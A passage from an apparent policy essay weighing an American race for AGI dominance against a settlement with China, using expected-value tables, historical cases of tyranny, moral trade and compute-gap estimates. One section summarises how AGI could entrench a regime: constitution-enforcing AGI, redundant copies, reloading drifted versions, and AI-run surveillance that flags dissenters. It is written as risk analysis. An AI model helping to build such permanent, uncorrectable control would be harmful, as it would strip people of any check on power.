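She might accept all of this and still disagree, because she can't vote out the American government either. Elections and courts make American leaders answer to Americans, but under American dominance she would have no way to check their power over her. His best arguments give her reasons to want a Chinese government that resembles Taiwan's, and to want limits on every powerful government, including his. To accept American dominance, she would also have to believe that Americans would treat people without a vote well, and her country's history with foreign powers gives her reason to doubt it.

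### How the yardstick changes the gap

By today's standards, the gap looks vast, because living in a free country instead of a police state changes almost everything about a person's life. Over the long term, the size of the gap depends on what a good future requires. The table gives three illustrative cases. Each number is an average over the many ways a given country's victory could turn out, on a scale where 0 is extinction and 1 is the best feasible future.

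| Yardstick | American-led | Chinese-led | Gap | Chinese-led as a share of American-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fussy | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 33% |
| Easygoing, welfare is enough | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 89% |
| Easygoing, freedom is essential | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 41% |

On the fussy view, very few futures come close to the best one, so a future led by either country would probably miss nearly all the possible value, and the difference between the two would be tiny by comparison. Forethought's estimates lend this some support. Even assuming that AI doesn't take over, one author expects the future to reach only 14–27% of its potential value, and the other expects 4–7%. Someone who holds this view could do more good by doubling the value of an American-led future, from 0.06 to 0.12, than by ensuring that the United States wins instead of China.

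But a tiny gap doesn't determine whether racing is better, because the fussy person expects little from any future and so also loses little in a catastrophe. If her value is linear, her choice depends on the last column, where her 33% is below the 45% at which settling becomes better. With the earlier odds and an equal split, racing is worth 0.040 to her and settling 0.038. This slight preference for racing depends on the ratio of two small chances, neither of which anyone can estimate well.

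On easygoing views, the gap depends on whether a good future needs freedom. People who mainly want everyone to be healthy, comfortable and safe may find a Chinese-led future almost as good, as Alexander does. For people who think nobody can live well under a government they can't criticise or remove, the gap is half of what is at stake, far more than on the fussy view. If value is linear, they too would slightly prefer racing (0.58) to settling (0.57). But easygoing views usually go with concave value, and on the square-root curve an equal settlement is worth 0.62 to them. Even people who would hate to live under Chinese rule may therefore do better to share the future than to gamble for all of it.

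## Fear of a rival's permanent rule as a reason to seek dominance

The calculations so far have treated a rival's victory as no worse than extinction. Some people think it would be much worse, and they may want to race even if their value is concave. An American with this view might race to prevent China from ruling her country forever, without caring about owning the other half of the galaxies.

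A cautious homeowner buys fire insurance even though she expects to pay the insurer more than she gets back, because losing the house would ruin her. A state that fears a rival's permanent rule may see dominance in AI as similar insurance against the worst outcome. The comparison is imperfect because racing adds to the risk of catastrophe, whereas buying insurance doesn't make a fire more likely. How much a state should give up for this protection depends on whether the rival's rule would really be permanent and whether racing makes that rule less likely.

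### Why the tyrannies of the last century ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks why twentieth-century totalitarian regimes didn't last. These governments tried to remake how people thought and lived, and they killed more than 100 million civilians. He doesn't think misery brought them down. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and lost power only because foreign armies defeated him.

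A totalitarian regime is most at risk when a new leader takes over. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened because their successors were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping largely returned farming to private hands.

Free neighbours made totalitarian regimes less stable. Senior officials who saw the outside world noticed that people there were richer and happier, and lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut off contact, as North Korea has, but then it would stop learning from other countries and eventually fall so far behind that they could remove it. Caplan concludes that totalitarianism would be much more stable in a world with no free countries. He puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years, and last at least another thousand,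 at 5%. He lowers this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall, and raises it to 25% if the number falls to one.

### How AI could make a regime last

A tyranny can fall when its own forces won't fire on protesters. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the East German security forces waiting there didn't shoot. The Berlin Wall opened a month later. But human reluctance is unreliable protection. In Beijing in June 1989, soldiers killed protesters even though one general, Xu Qinxian, had refused to lead his troops into the city.

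AI could remove even this protection. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. Anthropic cites Xinjiang, where the security services already combine facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring, and expects better AI to make such repression cheaper and far more pervasive.

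Caplan doubted that surveillance alone would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people afraid by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, but the reforms of Gorbachev, who had risen through the party, brought it down. The sceptics who mattered were hiding among its own officials, and Caplan thought a future regime might find such people with brain scans or genetic tests. AI could make this possible much sooner. Amodei describes a system that reads billions of conversations and lists everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so. Such a system might identify a reformer like Gorbachev while he was still a provincial official.

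"AGI and Lock-in", by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, explains how a regime could avoid the problem of succession. MacAskill summarises the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A ruler writes his aims into a constitution and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. He designs every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. He stores copies of the AGI in several places so no single accident or attack can destroy it. The working versions may drift from their original goals as they learn, so the regime regularly reloads the original and has it check them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to say what the US Constitution means, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

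A dictator might not need successors. If Stalin could have uploaded his mind in the 1950s, or trained an AGI to imitate him closely, he could have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A regime could also design its future citizens, most of whom would probably be AIs, to approve of it. MacAskill points out that such a dictatorship wouldn't need to spy on anyone, because nobody would want to rebel.

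All these methods require AI that faithfully keeps the goals its makers gave it. A regime that couldn't build such AI would be more likely to lose control than to rule forever. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that a regime would also have to dominate a substantial part of the world and then eliminate outside competition, internal resistance, and political and social change. But China's government already controls a great power, so it would start well ahead of an ordinary dictator.

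Caplan also thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a breakthrough in AI could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the others, because modern communications spread knowledge too quickly. If he was right, Americans have less to fear from a Chinese lead and less to gain from an American one. It would be inconsistent to expect one country's lead to become permanent and the other's to fade harmlessly without explaining the difference.

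In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, the economist Robin Hanson objects to the idea that such rule could last "forever", because he expects that even a power that dominated Earth would face competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. That matters for the value of the very distant future, but it would be little comfort to people living under the regime.

### When fear favours racing

To put this fear into the model, let the rival's total victory be worth −L. Extinction is still worth 0 and one's own total victory 1. Let b be the chance that a settlement collapses into the rival's victory, for example because China cheats and gets far ahead before anyone notices. The two strategies are then worth:

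- Racing: p − qL
- Settling: (1 − t − b)s^a − bL

If L, the loss from Chinese rule, rises by 1, the expected value of racing falls by q, the probability that a race ends in Chinese rule, and the expected value of settling falls by b, the probability that a deal does. Fear of Chinese rule is therefore a reason to race only for someone who thinks a deal is more likely than a race to lead to it (b > q).

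The table uses the same odds as before (p = 0.6, q = 0.2 and t = 0.05), an equal split and the square-root curve.

| Badness of the rival's victory | Racing | Settling, b = 0.05 | Settling, b = 0.15 | Settling, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 0 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| L = 2 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.27 | −0.41 |
| L = 10 | −1.40 | 0.14 | −0.93 | −3.61 |

If L is 2, settling is far better than racing when b is 0.05 and far worse when b is 0.4. The most surprising results are for b = 0.15, where an American who thinks Chinese rule would be no worse than extinction should race, but one who thinks it would be much worse should settle, because the deal carries a 15% chance of Chinese rule and the race carries 20%. People who argue for a race by describing the horrors of a Chinese victory skip the question of whether racing makes that victory less likely than a deal would.

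An L of 2 is already extreme. Someone who holds this value would rather see humanity die out than accept a gamble with a 60% chance of total victory and a 40% chance of the rival's permanent rule. Caplan wonders whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction, so the view isn't absurd. But many people would rather have their grandchildren live under a dictator than not live at all. For them, a rival's victory has some positive value, so this argument for racing doesn't apply.

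For b to exceed q, the collapse of a deal must leave the United States in a worse position than it is in today. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a deal breaks down. If the race then resumes at today's odds, China has a 20% chance of winning it, and b is only 0.1. For b to reach 0.4, China would need an 80% chance of winning the race after a breakdown. Its odds could be that high if American laboratories kept to the limits for years while Chinese ones secretly ignored them. That is much less likely if the United States keeps its chips and researchers and can see clearly what China is doing.

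### Denying a monopoly without holding one

A country that fears a rival's permanent rule has to stop the rival from gaining sole control, but it doesn't need sole control for itself. Amodei partly accepts this. He argues that a country can defend itself against AI-guided drones, cyberattacks and propaganda only if it has comparably powerful AI, so its safety depends on a balance of power. This is an argument for keeping up with rivals, but he also writes that democracies have to "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. To justify outclassing them, he adds the familiar argument that a lead in AI compounds.

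Deterrence by sabotage could also keep a rival from gaining a monopoly. Suppose that under MAIM there is a 5% chance that China gains one anyway and a 10% chance of a war that leaves nothing of value. Otherwise each side keeps half the future. With L at 2 and the square-root curve, deterrence is worth 0.50 to Americans, while racing is worth 0.20. These odds are invented, but they show that an imperfect deterrent can protect against the worst outcome better than a race that the United States will probably win.

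A defender of dominance has a strong reply, which is that deterrence has to work every year, whereas a race has to be won only once. If China had a 1% chance of breaking through each year, the risk would reach about 20% after 22 years, the same as the chance of losing the race. Nuclear weapons may not keep deterrence working either. Amodei worries that AI could influence the people who operate them, or use propaganda and surveillance to take over a country so gradually that a nuclear response never seemed warranted. Deterrence is therefore a better answer to the fear of lock-in if it has to last only a few years and leads to something safer than if it has to last permanently.

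But victory prevents permanent tyranny only if the victor stays free. Caplan's estimates of 0.1% and 25% differ because of how many independent countries remain, regardless of which country absorbed the others. Although he expected any world government to begin democratically, he gave it a substantial chance of becoming totalitarian because no free country would remain to show people a better life. His numbers are guesses made long before today's AI, but his reasoning applies to an American monopoly as well as a Chinese one.

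If one in ten American victories ended in a domestic tyranny that Americans would find as bad as Chinese rule, racing would be worth only 0.02. If the American half of a settlement carried the same risk, settling with b at 0.05 would still be worth 0.29.

Denial also has a serious drawback, because it protects Americans but does nothing for people in China. Amodei fears a world split into autocratic spheres, as in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which no power can conquer the others but each can repress its own people indefinitely. MacAskill likewise thinks that a country could lock in its own regime without ruling the world, as long as it kept a stable share of power. The example of free neighbours helped to end earlier tyrannies. A settlement would preserve such neighbours, but their example can't persuade AI officials designed never to doubt the regime.

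An American who cares a great deal about tyranny in China's half of a settlement may still prefer to race. When b is 0.05 and L is 2, racing is better if permanent tyranny there would subtract more than about 0.37 from the value of the settlement, roughly half of what the American share is worth. She would then be racing to free the Chinese rather than to protect her own country. She should ask whether they would want her to take that risk on their behalf, since a fifth of such races end in catastrophe for them too.

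### The same fear in Beijing

Chinese leaders have good reason to think that an American victory would be permanent and directed against them. Amodei wants democracies to help their intelligence services "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also raises the possibility that people can't accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. A Politburo member who read this would conclude that American dominance meant the end of the Communist Party. An ordinary Chinese citizen might welcome that and still dread a foreign power that no one could ever remove.

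In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel less safe, and the other responds in kind. Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a hostile reply to Amodei, criticizes him for never discussing this. The magazine also finds his word "entente" ominous, because the pre-1914 alliances of that name helped turn a local conflict into a world war.

The model shows how such a spiral could begin. Suppose both countries set L at 2 and have square-root curves. China puts its chance of winning a race at 50% and America's at 30%, so racing is worth −0.10 to China. At first, each government sees a 5% chance that a deal would collapse into the other's victory, so both prefer the deal. Washington would prefer to race if it came to put that chance above 17%, and Beijing would if it came to put it above 29%.

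Suppose Washington builds up a large lead in chips as a precaution. Beijing sees that it would be nearly helpless if the deal failed, so it hides some of its laboratories. American spies notice, and Washington raises its estimate of the threat. Both governments may end up racing even though neither wanted to rule the other.

A weaker state that knows it is weak reacts differently. If China accepted that it had only a 20% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing, racing would be worth −1.0 to it, and it would prefer a deal unless the deal had more than about a 62% chance of collapsing. Fear could then make China eager to negotiate, but it could also make China willing to take great risks to sabotage the American project, especially if Washington refused to talk.

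### Whether the two sides' intentions differ

Supporters of American dominance may answer that the fears aren't equal, because the United States wouldn't abuse its victory and China would. Anthropic says that its concern is with the Chinese Communist Party, which it calls the regime best able to use AI to entrench authoritarian rule, and that it doesn't seek to undermine the interests of the Chinese people. That distinction may be sincere, but it can't reassure the party's leaders, who decide whether China races.

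From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it didn't use them to impose its rule on the Soviet Union. That is some evidence of good intentions, though it had few bombs at first and couldn't have been sure of winning a war. Stalin wasn't reassured. Caplan recounts that he made the bomb the overriding priority of the Soviet economy and got it very quickly. So even if American intentions are better, a rival that doesn't believe they are will race anyway.

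Current Affairs denies that they are better. It argues that Amodei confuses autocratic governments, which mistreat their own people, with aggressive ones, which threaten others. It considers the American record on aggression much worse, citing the Vietnam War, the wars that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, the seizure of Venezuela's president and threats to take Greenland by force. The distinction is useful, and Americans who ask the world to trust them need an answer to this list. But the magazine is too generous to China, which took control of Tibet in the 1950s, invaded Vietnam in 1979 and now threatens Taiwan. China has also been weaker than the United States throughout this period, so we can infer little from its record about what it would do with a decisive advantage.

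Caplan's account of the succession problem suggests why even an inward-looking tyranny might want to control its neighbours. If the example of free countries turns the tyranny's future leaders into reformers, it can protect itself by eliminating those countries. However, he thinks this pressure is weak for authoritarian governments that stop short of totalitarianism, among which he included post-Mao China. Such governments often provide enough prosperity that their officials can travel abroad without losing faith. AI could weaken the pressure further by letting a regime guarantee its successors' loyalty, so that it has nothing to fear from a free country's example. The regime might still want to rule the world out of ambition or a belief in its own mission, and those motives could also lead a democracy to seek permanent control.

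## What moral trade could add to a settlement

So far, a settlement has meant a division in which each country does as it likes with its share. But two countries that want different things can also bargain over how each uses its share, and both may end up better off than with the division alone.

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines the term as any trade made possible by differences between people's moral views. In its main example, Victoria is a vegetarian who gives little to the poor, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty but eats meat because it's convenient. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty and he will stop eating meat. Both think the deal makes the world better, even though neither has changed the other's mind.

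Even direct opponents can trade. If one person plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control and another plans to give $1,000 to a campaign against it, their gifts roughly cancel out. Both would prefer an agreement to give the money to Oxfam instead. Rival governments are in a similar position when they buy weapons that offset each other.

### How both sides can gain

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each movement has an even chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

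They could instead agree to keep some of every species but remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals don't depend on. If each movement considers this deal 60% as good as total victory, both get 60 for certain instead of 50 on average. They gain because each gives up what matters least to it.

A gain of this kind can change the choice between racing and settling. For an American with linear value who sees no good in a Chinese-run future, racing is worth 0.60 and an equal split 0.475, with the odds used earlier. Suppose each country runs its half in a way that gives up 5% of that half's value by its own standards but achieves 35% by the other country's standards. The American then gets 0.65 of the full value (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.35), which a 5% risk of catastrophe reduces to about 0.62, so settling becomes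 slightly better than racing.

Settling is better if the net gain from trade is at least about 26% of the value of half the resources. This threshold is well below the earlier one of 45% for the value of Chinese-held resources, because gains from trade come only with a settlement. If China had already won everything, it would have little reason to trade.

### What the two sides could exchange

Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay on convergence and compromise, list several differences that would still make trade worthwhile in a very advanced society. People may want different resources. For example, a group that runs digital minds needs energy from stars, while a group that builds with metal needs planets. People may also want different places, if some are attached to our solar system and others don't care where they live. And they may want resources at different times, since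 someone who wants to help people alive today needs them soon, while someone else may be happy to wait.

Attitudes to risk can differ too. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes two people, Annie and Bob, who will each have either 100 units of wealth or 10, with equal probability, depending on how rich the world becomes. Annie cares only about her average wealth, but Bob's utility is logarithmic in wealth, so the bad case worries him more. If they agree in advance that he will give her 30 units in the good case and she will give him 8 in the bad one, her average rises from 55 to 66. Bob also gains, because the original gamble was as good to him as a guaranteed 31.6 units, and the new one is as good as 35.5.

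The largest gains may come from hybrid goods, which serve two sets of values with the same resources. If one group wants people to be blissful and another wants them to be wise, a society of blissful, wise people could nearly satisfy both. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such views resource-compatible.

A Chinese–American version might guarantee everyone in the Chinese half the right to leave and everyone in the American half a decent income. Each guarantee could be a small concession for the country that gave it and valuable to the other. But the right to leave might not be a small concession for a regime that fears losing its people, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall.

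### One galaxy for some and the rest for others

Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example of a trade between two groups. One holds ordinary moral views and would be almost completely satisfied if the Milky Way became a common-sense utopia. The other consists of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the utilitarians take every other reachable galaxy, both get nearly everything they want. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so the utilitarians give up only one 20-billionth of the total.

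This can work even if one group is much weaker. Suppose the ordinary group has a 10% chance of winning a race, the utilitarians have a 90% chance, and the winner would leave the loser nothing. The deal raises the ordinary group's expected share of what it wants from about 10% to nearly 100%, and the utilitarians' from 90% to nearly 100%.

If the groups began with equal shares, the ordinary group would give up almost ten billion galaxies. It would hardly miss them, so it should accept something small in return, such as help for people alive today or stricter safeguards against disasters that threaten everyone.

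The United States and China each have members of both groups. Instead of dividing space by nationality, the majorities in the two countries could share the space near home and leave most of the distant galaxies to the people in either country who care about them.

Sharing with people who are easily satisfied takes very few resources. Setting aside a galaxy for each of a thousand moral views would use one 20-millionth of the galaxies within reach. Moorhouse and MacAskill think we should be generous in this way because nobody knows which moral view is right.

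But some wants are harder to satisfy than they look. Control of one galaxy won't satisfy a ruler who wants supremacy, or someone who wants no one anywhere to be tortured. People may also become harder to satisfy as they grow rich. Someone who lacks security today might give up a lot of distant space to get it, but once she has it, her remaining wants may have no natural limit.

### When there is little to gain

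Some values give agents nothing to gain from trade. Tomasik imagines one agent that wants only paperclips and another that wants only staples, each valuing every additional item as much as the last. The paperclip agent is twice as likely to win a fight, so it could take two-thirds of all resources in a compromise. Each agent would be indifferent between its share of the compromise and its chance of winning everything. If someone designed a staple that could hold a paperclip inside it, both could gain. The staple agent could also offer to include the paperclips in return for a larger share.

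Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) points out that trade between two equal parties with linear value can at most double what each gets, even with a perfect hybrid, because each already controls half the resources. Doubling would be far more than enough to make settling better than racing in the example above. But Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that two linear views would come close to doubling, because the best use of a galaxy on one view is probably almost worthless on the other.

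Similar values can leave less room for trade than very different ones. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe two people who both care most about worship but worship different gods, and a third who cares mostly about the environment. Either worshipper can trade with the environmentalist, but the worshippers would find it harder to trade with each other because no temple can be devoted exclusively to both gods. Two governments have the same problem if each wants its own political system to become the model for humanity. They would find it easier to trade if one cared about prestige and the other about living standards.

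Gains can be much larger when many people trade. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a galaxy. Each could fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with flourishing civilisations, which everyone values a thousandth as much as simulations of themselves. Without an agreement, they all choose the simulations. If they all agree to create civilisations, each person gets a million galaxies of something they value a thousandth as much, instead of one galaxy of simulations, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

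Two rulers who controlled everything would turn that deal down, because each would get only twice as much of something worth a thousandth as much. Forethought therefore favours spreading power widely. It also expects people to free-ride, since everyone would prefer to keep their own simulations while others paid for the civilisations, but a government can overcome this with taxes. These results depend on people's values. Forethought notes that wider sharing would not help if, for example, people always spent a fixed fraction of their wealth on shared goals. If the results hold, a settlement between two dictators could miss most of the gains available to two free peoples.

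### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

Once one country is clearly going to win, it has little reason to share. Forethought therefore asks whether the United States and China should agree to share future resources while neither knows who will win.

In its example, each country controls 10 units today. Whoever gains a decisive advantage will control 10,000, and the loser will have 1. Both countries put their chance of winning at 50%, and both value units logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to them. Each therefore values the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units, because 100 is as many tenfold steps above 1 as it is below 10,000. An equal split would give each country 5,000, and both would prefer that to racing unless one country's chance of winning were above about 92%.

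The deal looks so good because of the shape of the value curve. If value were linear, an equal split would gain nothing, since the example leaves out the risk of catastrophe. Both governments must also agree on the odds and expect that without a deal one of them will take nearly everything. They also need a way to enforce the agreement against a country that later finds it could win by breaking it.

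Forethought shows that in this model, waiting shrinks the surplus on average, whatever the odds are today. At even odds, the surplus left after each country gets the least it would accept is 9,800 of the 10,000 units. If a year's news shifted the odds to 90–10 in either direction, about 6,000 would remain, and at 99–1 fewer than 900. The leader may want to hold out for better terms, but the weaker country can offer it a larger share now, taken from the surplus that delay would destroy.

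The main worry is that people would make these deals before they understood them. We don't let children sign long-term employment contracts, because they may not appreciate what they are giving up. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a few insiders became very rich. A government that signed away half the reachable universe would be acting for citizens who had hardly thought about how they might want to use it.

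Forethought suggests several safeguards. The parties could give a future AI that they both trust the power to cancel the deal if it was clearly unwise when they signed it. They could also limit the deal to resources that will be useful within, say, 20 years. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know what Antarctica's resources would turn out to be worth. But an expiry date gives both sides a reason to race for a stronger position before the next round of talks.

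Another safeguard is to cap how much anyone can commit. Forethought suggests letting individuals stake no more than a tenth of their eventual claim, and a cap may suit states even better. Suppose each country in the example promised the other a tenth of whatever it ended up with. The winner would have about 9,000 units and the loser about 1,000 instead of 1. On the logarithmic curve, this promise achieves about 87% of the gain from an equal split and reduces the difference between winning and losing by about three-quarters, which makes racing less tempting. The winner would still decide later what to do with the other nine-tenths.

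### Threats that make bargaining worse than no contact

In ordinary trade, anyone who dislikes an offer can refuse it and be no worse off, but extortion removes that protection. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over some of his resources. If he pays, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals may suffer, so either way he would prefer that Alice did not exist.

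Governments have exploited each other's values in this way. From the 1960s until 1989, West Germany paid East Germany to release more than 30,000 political prisoners. Each release did good by West German standards, but the payments also gave East Germany a reason to keep arresting people. Ord discusses the same problem with a person who starts eating meat in the hope that someone will pay him to stop. He thinks people would stop offering to pay if the offers did more harm than good, but it is harder to stop when the victims are already in prison.

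Carrying out even a few threats could destroy much of the value of the future. Suppose people use 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats they can. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate that if bads count as much as goods, the future loses only 2 percentage points of its value, because 1% of the resources produces something bad instead of something good. If bads count a hundred times as much, the future becomes worse than nothing. In the earlier example of trade, settling was worth 0.62 to an American with linear value. If bads count ten times as much as goods, that falls to about 0.52, well below the 0.60 she expected from racing.

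Threats can do harm even if nobody carries them out. People with good values may be the least willing to make them, so they could lose most of their resources to more ruthless people. Laws against blackmail help only partly, because it is hard to write a rule that forbids every destructive threat and still permits hard bargaining. For example, if a country says it will clear its rainforest unless foreigners pay, some people will call that extortion and others a fair price for giving up farmland.

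This objection is one of the better arguments for the dominance strategy, since a country that rules alone has no foreign rival to threaten it. But factions within the winning country could still threaten one another. Two governments racing for AGI would also have reasons to make threats, and less reason to hold back than if they had reached a settlement.

One proposed defence is to make threats less destructive. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) considers AI agents that bargain on people's behalf. The owner gives the agent a surrogate goal, something harmless that the agent treats as equally important to the owner's real goal. Someone who wants to extort the agent can then threaten the surrogate goal and expect the same response, but carrying out the threat would destroy nothing that matters. To encourage extorters to target the surrogate, the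 owner could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the real goal.

Unlike a vow never to give in, adopting a surrogate goal doesn't make the other side worse off, so they have less reason to resist it. But it works only if they believe that the agent really cares about the surrogate. An AI's owner might prove this by letting others inspect the AI. A president would find it much harder to convince Beijing that Americans would make real concessions to save something worthless. Extortion would also still transfer resources to whoever makes the threats.

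### Whether governments can make these trades

States already make small moral trades. Pelc (2025), in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, describes the Amazon Fund, through which Norway pays to reduce deforestation in Brazil. Both countries may value the forest, but Norway is richer and will pay more to protect it. Pelc also interprets the labour and human rights clauses in many trade agreements as moral trades, in which rich countries offer market access in exchange for conduct closer to their own values.

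These trades are modest, and either side can stop them. Norway suspended its payments in 2019 during a dispute with Brazil's government and later resumed them. States that agreed to a permanent division of space could not later suspend or revise it.

A government also has to know that its concession will change what the other side does. Ord calls this counterfactual trust. Victoria must believe that Paul wouldn't have given up meat anyway, and no contract can guarantee that. Likewise, if the United States relaxed its chip controls in return for a Chinese promise to keep AI under human control, China might be promising something it already wanted for its own reasons.

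Rivalry makes suitable trades harder to find. Pelc argues that political polarisation does this within countries by making every issue part of one contest between two parties. The same can happen between countries. If Washington and Beijing see chips, trade, Taiwan and human rights as parts of a single struggle, neither can easily give way on an issue that matters more to the other.

Citizens may accept moral trade more readily from one another than from politicians. Pelc surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election and found large majorities open to deals in which opponents on party politics or abortion would both give to a neutral cause instead of to their own sides. But people became less willing after reading about vote-trading in the legislature, perhaps because they disapprove of politicians making such deals. Offering people money for something they hold sacred can also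 make them less willing to compromise, as Tomasik notes. For example, offering China computer chips in exchange for concessions on Taiwan would probably cause outrage. People may still exchange one sacred value for another.

Governments are also poor representatives of moral views, which cross borders and divide citizens. A Chinese Buddhist and an American vegetarian might gain a lot from pooling their influence, but neither government is likely to bargain for the values they share. The two states could instead agree only on how much each country gets, then let their citizens own and trade parts of their country's share. People with many more moral views would then have something to bargain with. The Russian vouchers show why citizens would need protection at first, and Beijing might refuse to give them property it couldn't control.

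What each party gets depends on its power, however the trade is organised. Tomasik accepts that "might makes right" in such bargains. In one of his calculations, the ecologists have an 80% chance of victory and the welfarists 20%. A standard bargaining rule gives the ecologists 88% of what they want and the welfarists 34%. Both do better than they would by fighting, but a group with no chance of winning would have no claim to anything.

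Ord warns that a moral trade can make the world worse by the standards of people who took no part in it. He thinks this harm is unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade. A division of the future between the US and Chinese governments would not meet that condition, since almost four-fifths of humanity lives outside the two countries. Animals, digital minds and people not yet born can't bargain at all, so they would depend on a negotiator caring enough about them to give up something else.

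## Whether a race can be won, and at what risk

A government sure of winning a race would have little reason to trade with its rival. The earlier calculations used a 60% chance of the United States winning only as an illustration. To win, the United States would have to reach AGI far enough ahead of its rival, a nuclear power, to impose terms on it, without starting a war or losing control of the AGI.

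### How far ahead the United States is

The United States is far ahead of China in computing power. Huawei runs one of China's largest AI data centres at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, and estimates of Huawei's sales to judge which chips were inside. They concluded that the site has as much computing power as about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though the figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

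The gap in chip production is at least as wide. Huawei's output of computing power is about 4% of Nvidia's, and Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up by 2030 (*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, 2026). One obstacle is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which would put Huawei's output at about 1% of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's.

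Washington could narrow this gap itself by allowing chip exports. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s so far. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new data centre, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Horinger has about 113,000 chips in operation.

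The gap between the models themselves looks much smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models performed 6% worse than American ones in June, compared with 10–15% over the previous year. In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily put the gap at about 3% (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). But in late November Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models as much as nine months behind.

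These figures are compatible because a small difference in test scores can reflect a large difference in ability. If an American model answers 97% of questions correctly and a Chinese model 94%, the gap is only three points, but the Chinese model makes twice as many mistakes. Public tests also exclude any stronger models that companies haven't released. The evidence seems to support a lag of several months, perhaps growing to nine.

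Such a short lag is surprising when one side makes 25 times as much computing power. Chinese laboratories use their chips efficiently, rent or smuggle American ones, and learn from American models through distillation. But distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so it wouldn't help China copy a system that an American company kept for its own research. The gap in chips may therefore matter more once AI systems do most of that research.

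The two countries may also be pursuing different goals. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, goes further than CNAS on this point. He told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use and are not aiming for AGI. If he is right, an American sprint for AGI might prompt China to start racing. China could also gain a good deal of power by using slightly weaker models throughout its economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that, with AGI, a state might gain more by spreading the technology widely than by developing it first. They expect a decisive military advantage mainly from superintelligence.

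### Whether a lead of months could be decisive

If automated research sped up progress tenfold, a nine-month lead would equal seven and a half years of ordinary progress. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive gap is the Gulf War, where the gap was perhaps 20 or 30 years and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. To open a gap that wide in nine months, progress would have to speed up between 27 and 40 times.

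Katzke and Futerman argue that a lead over a nuclear power is decisive only if it neutralises that power's deterrent and arrives too suddenly for rivals to respond. If progress were gradual, other states could build similar systems or interfere long before the lead became decisive. On this argument, a state is unlikely to achieve dominance gradually, at least by military means.

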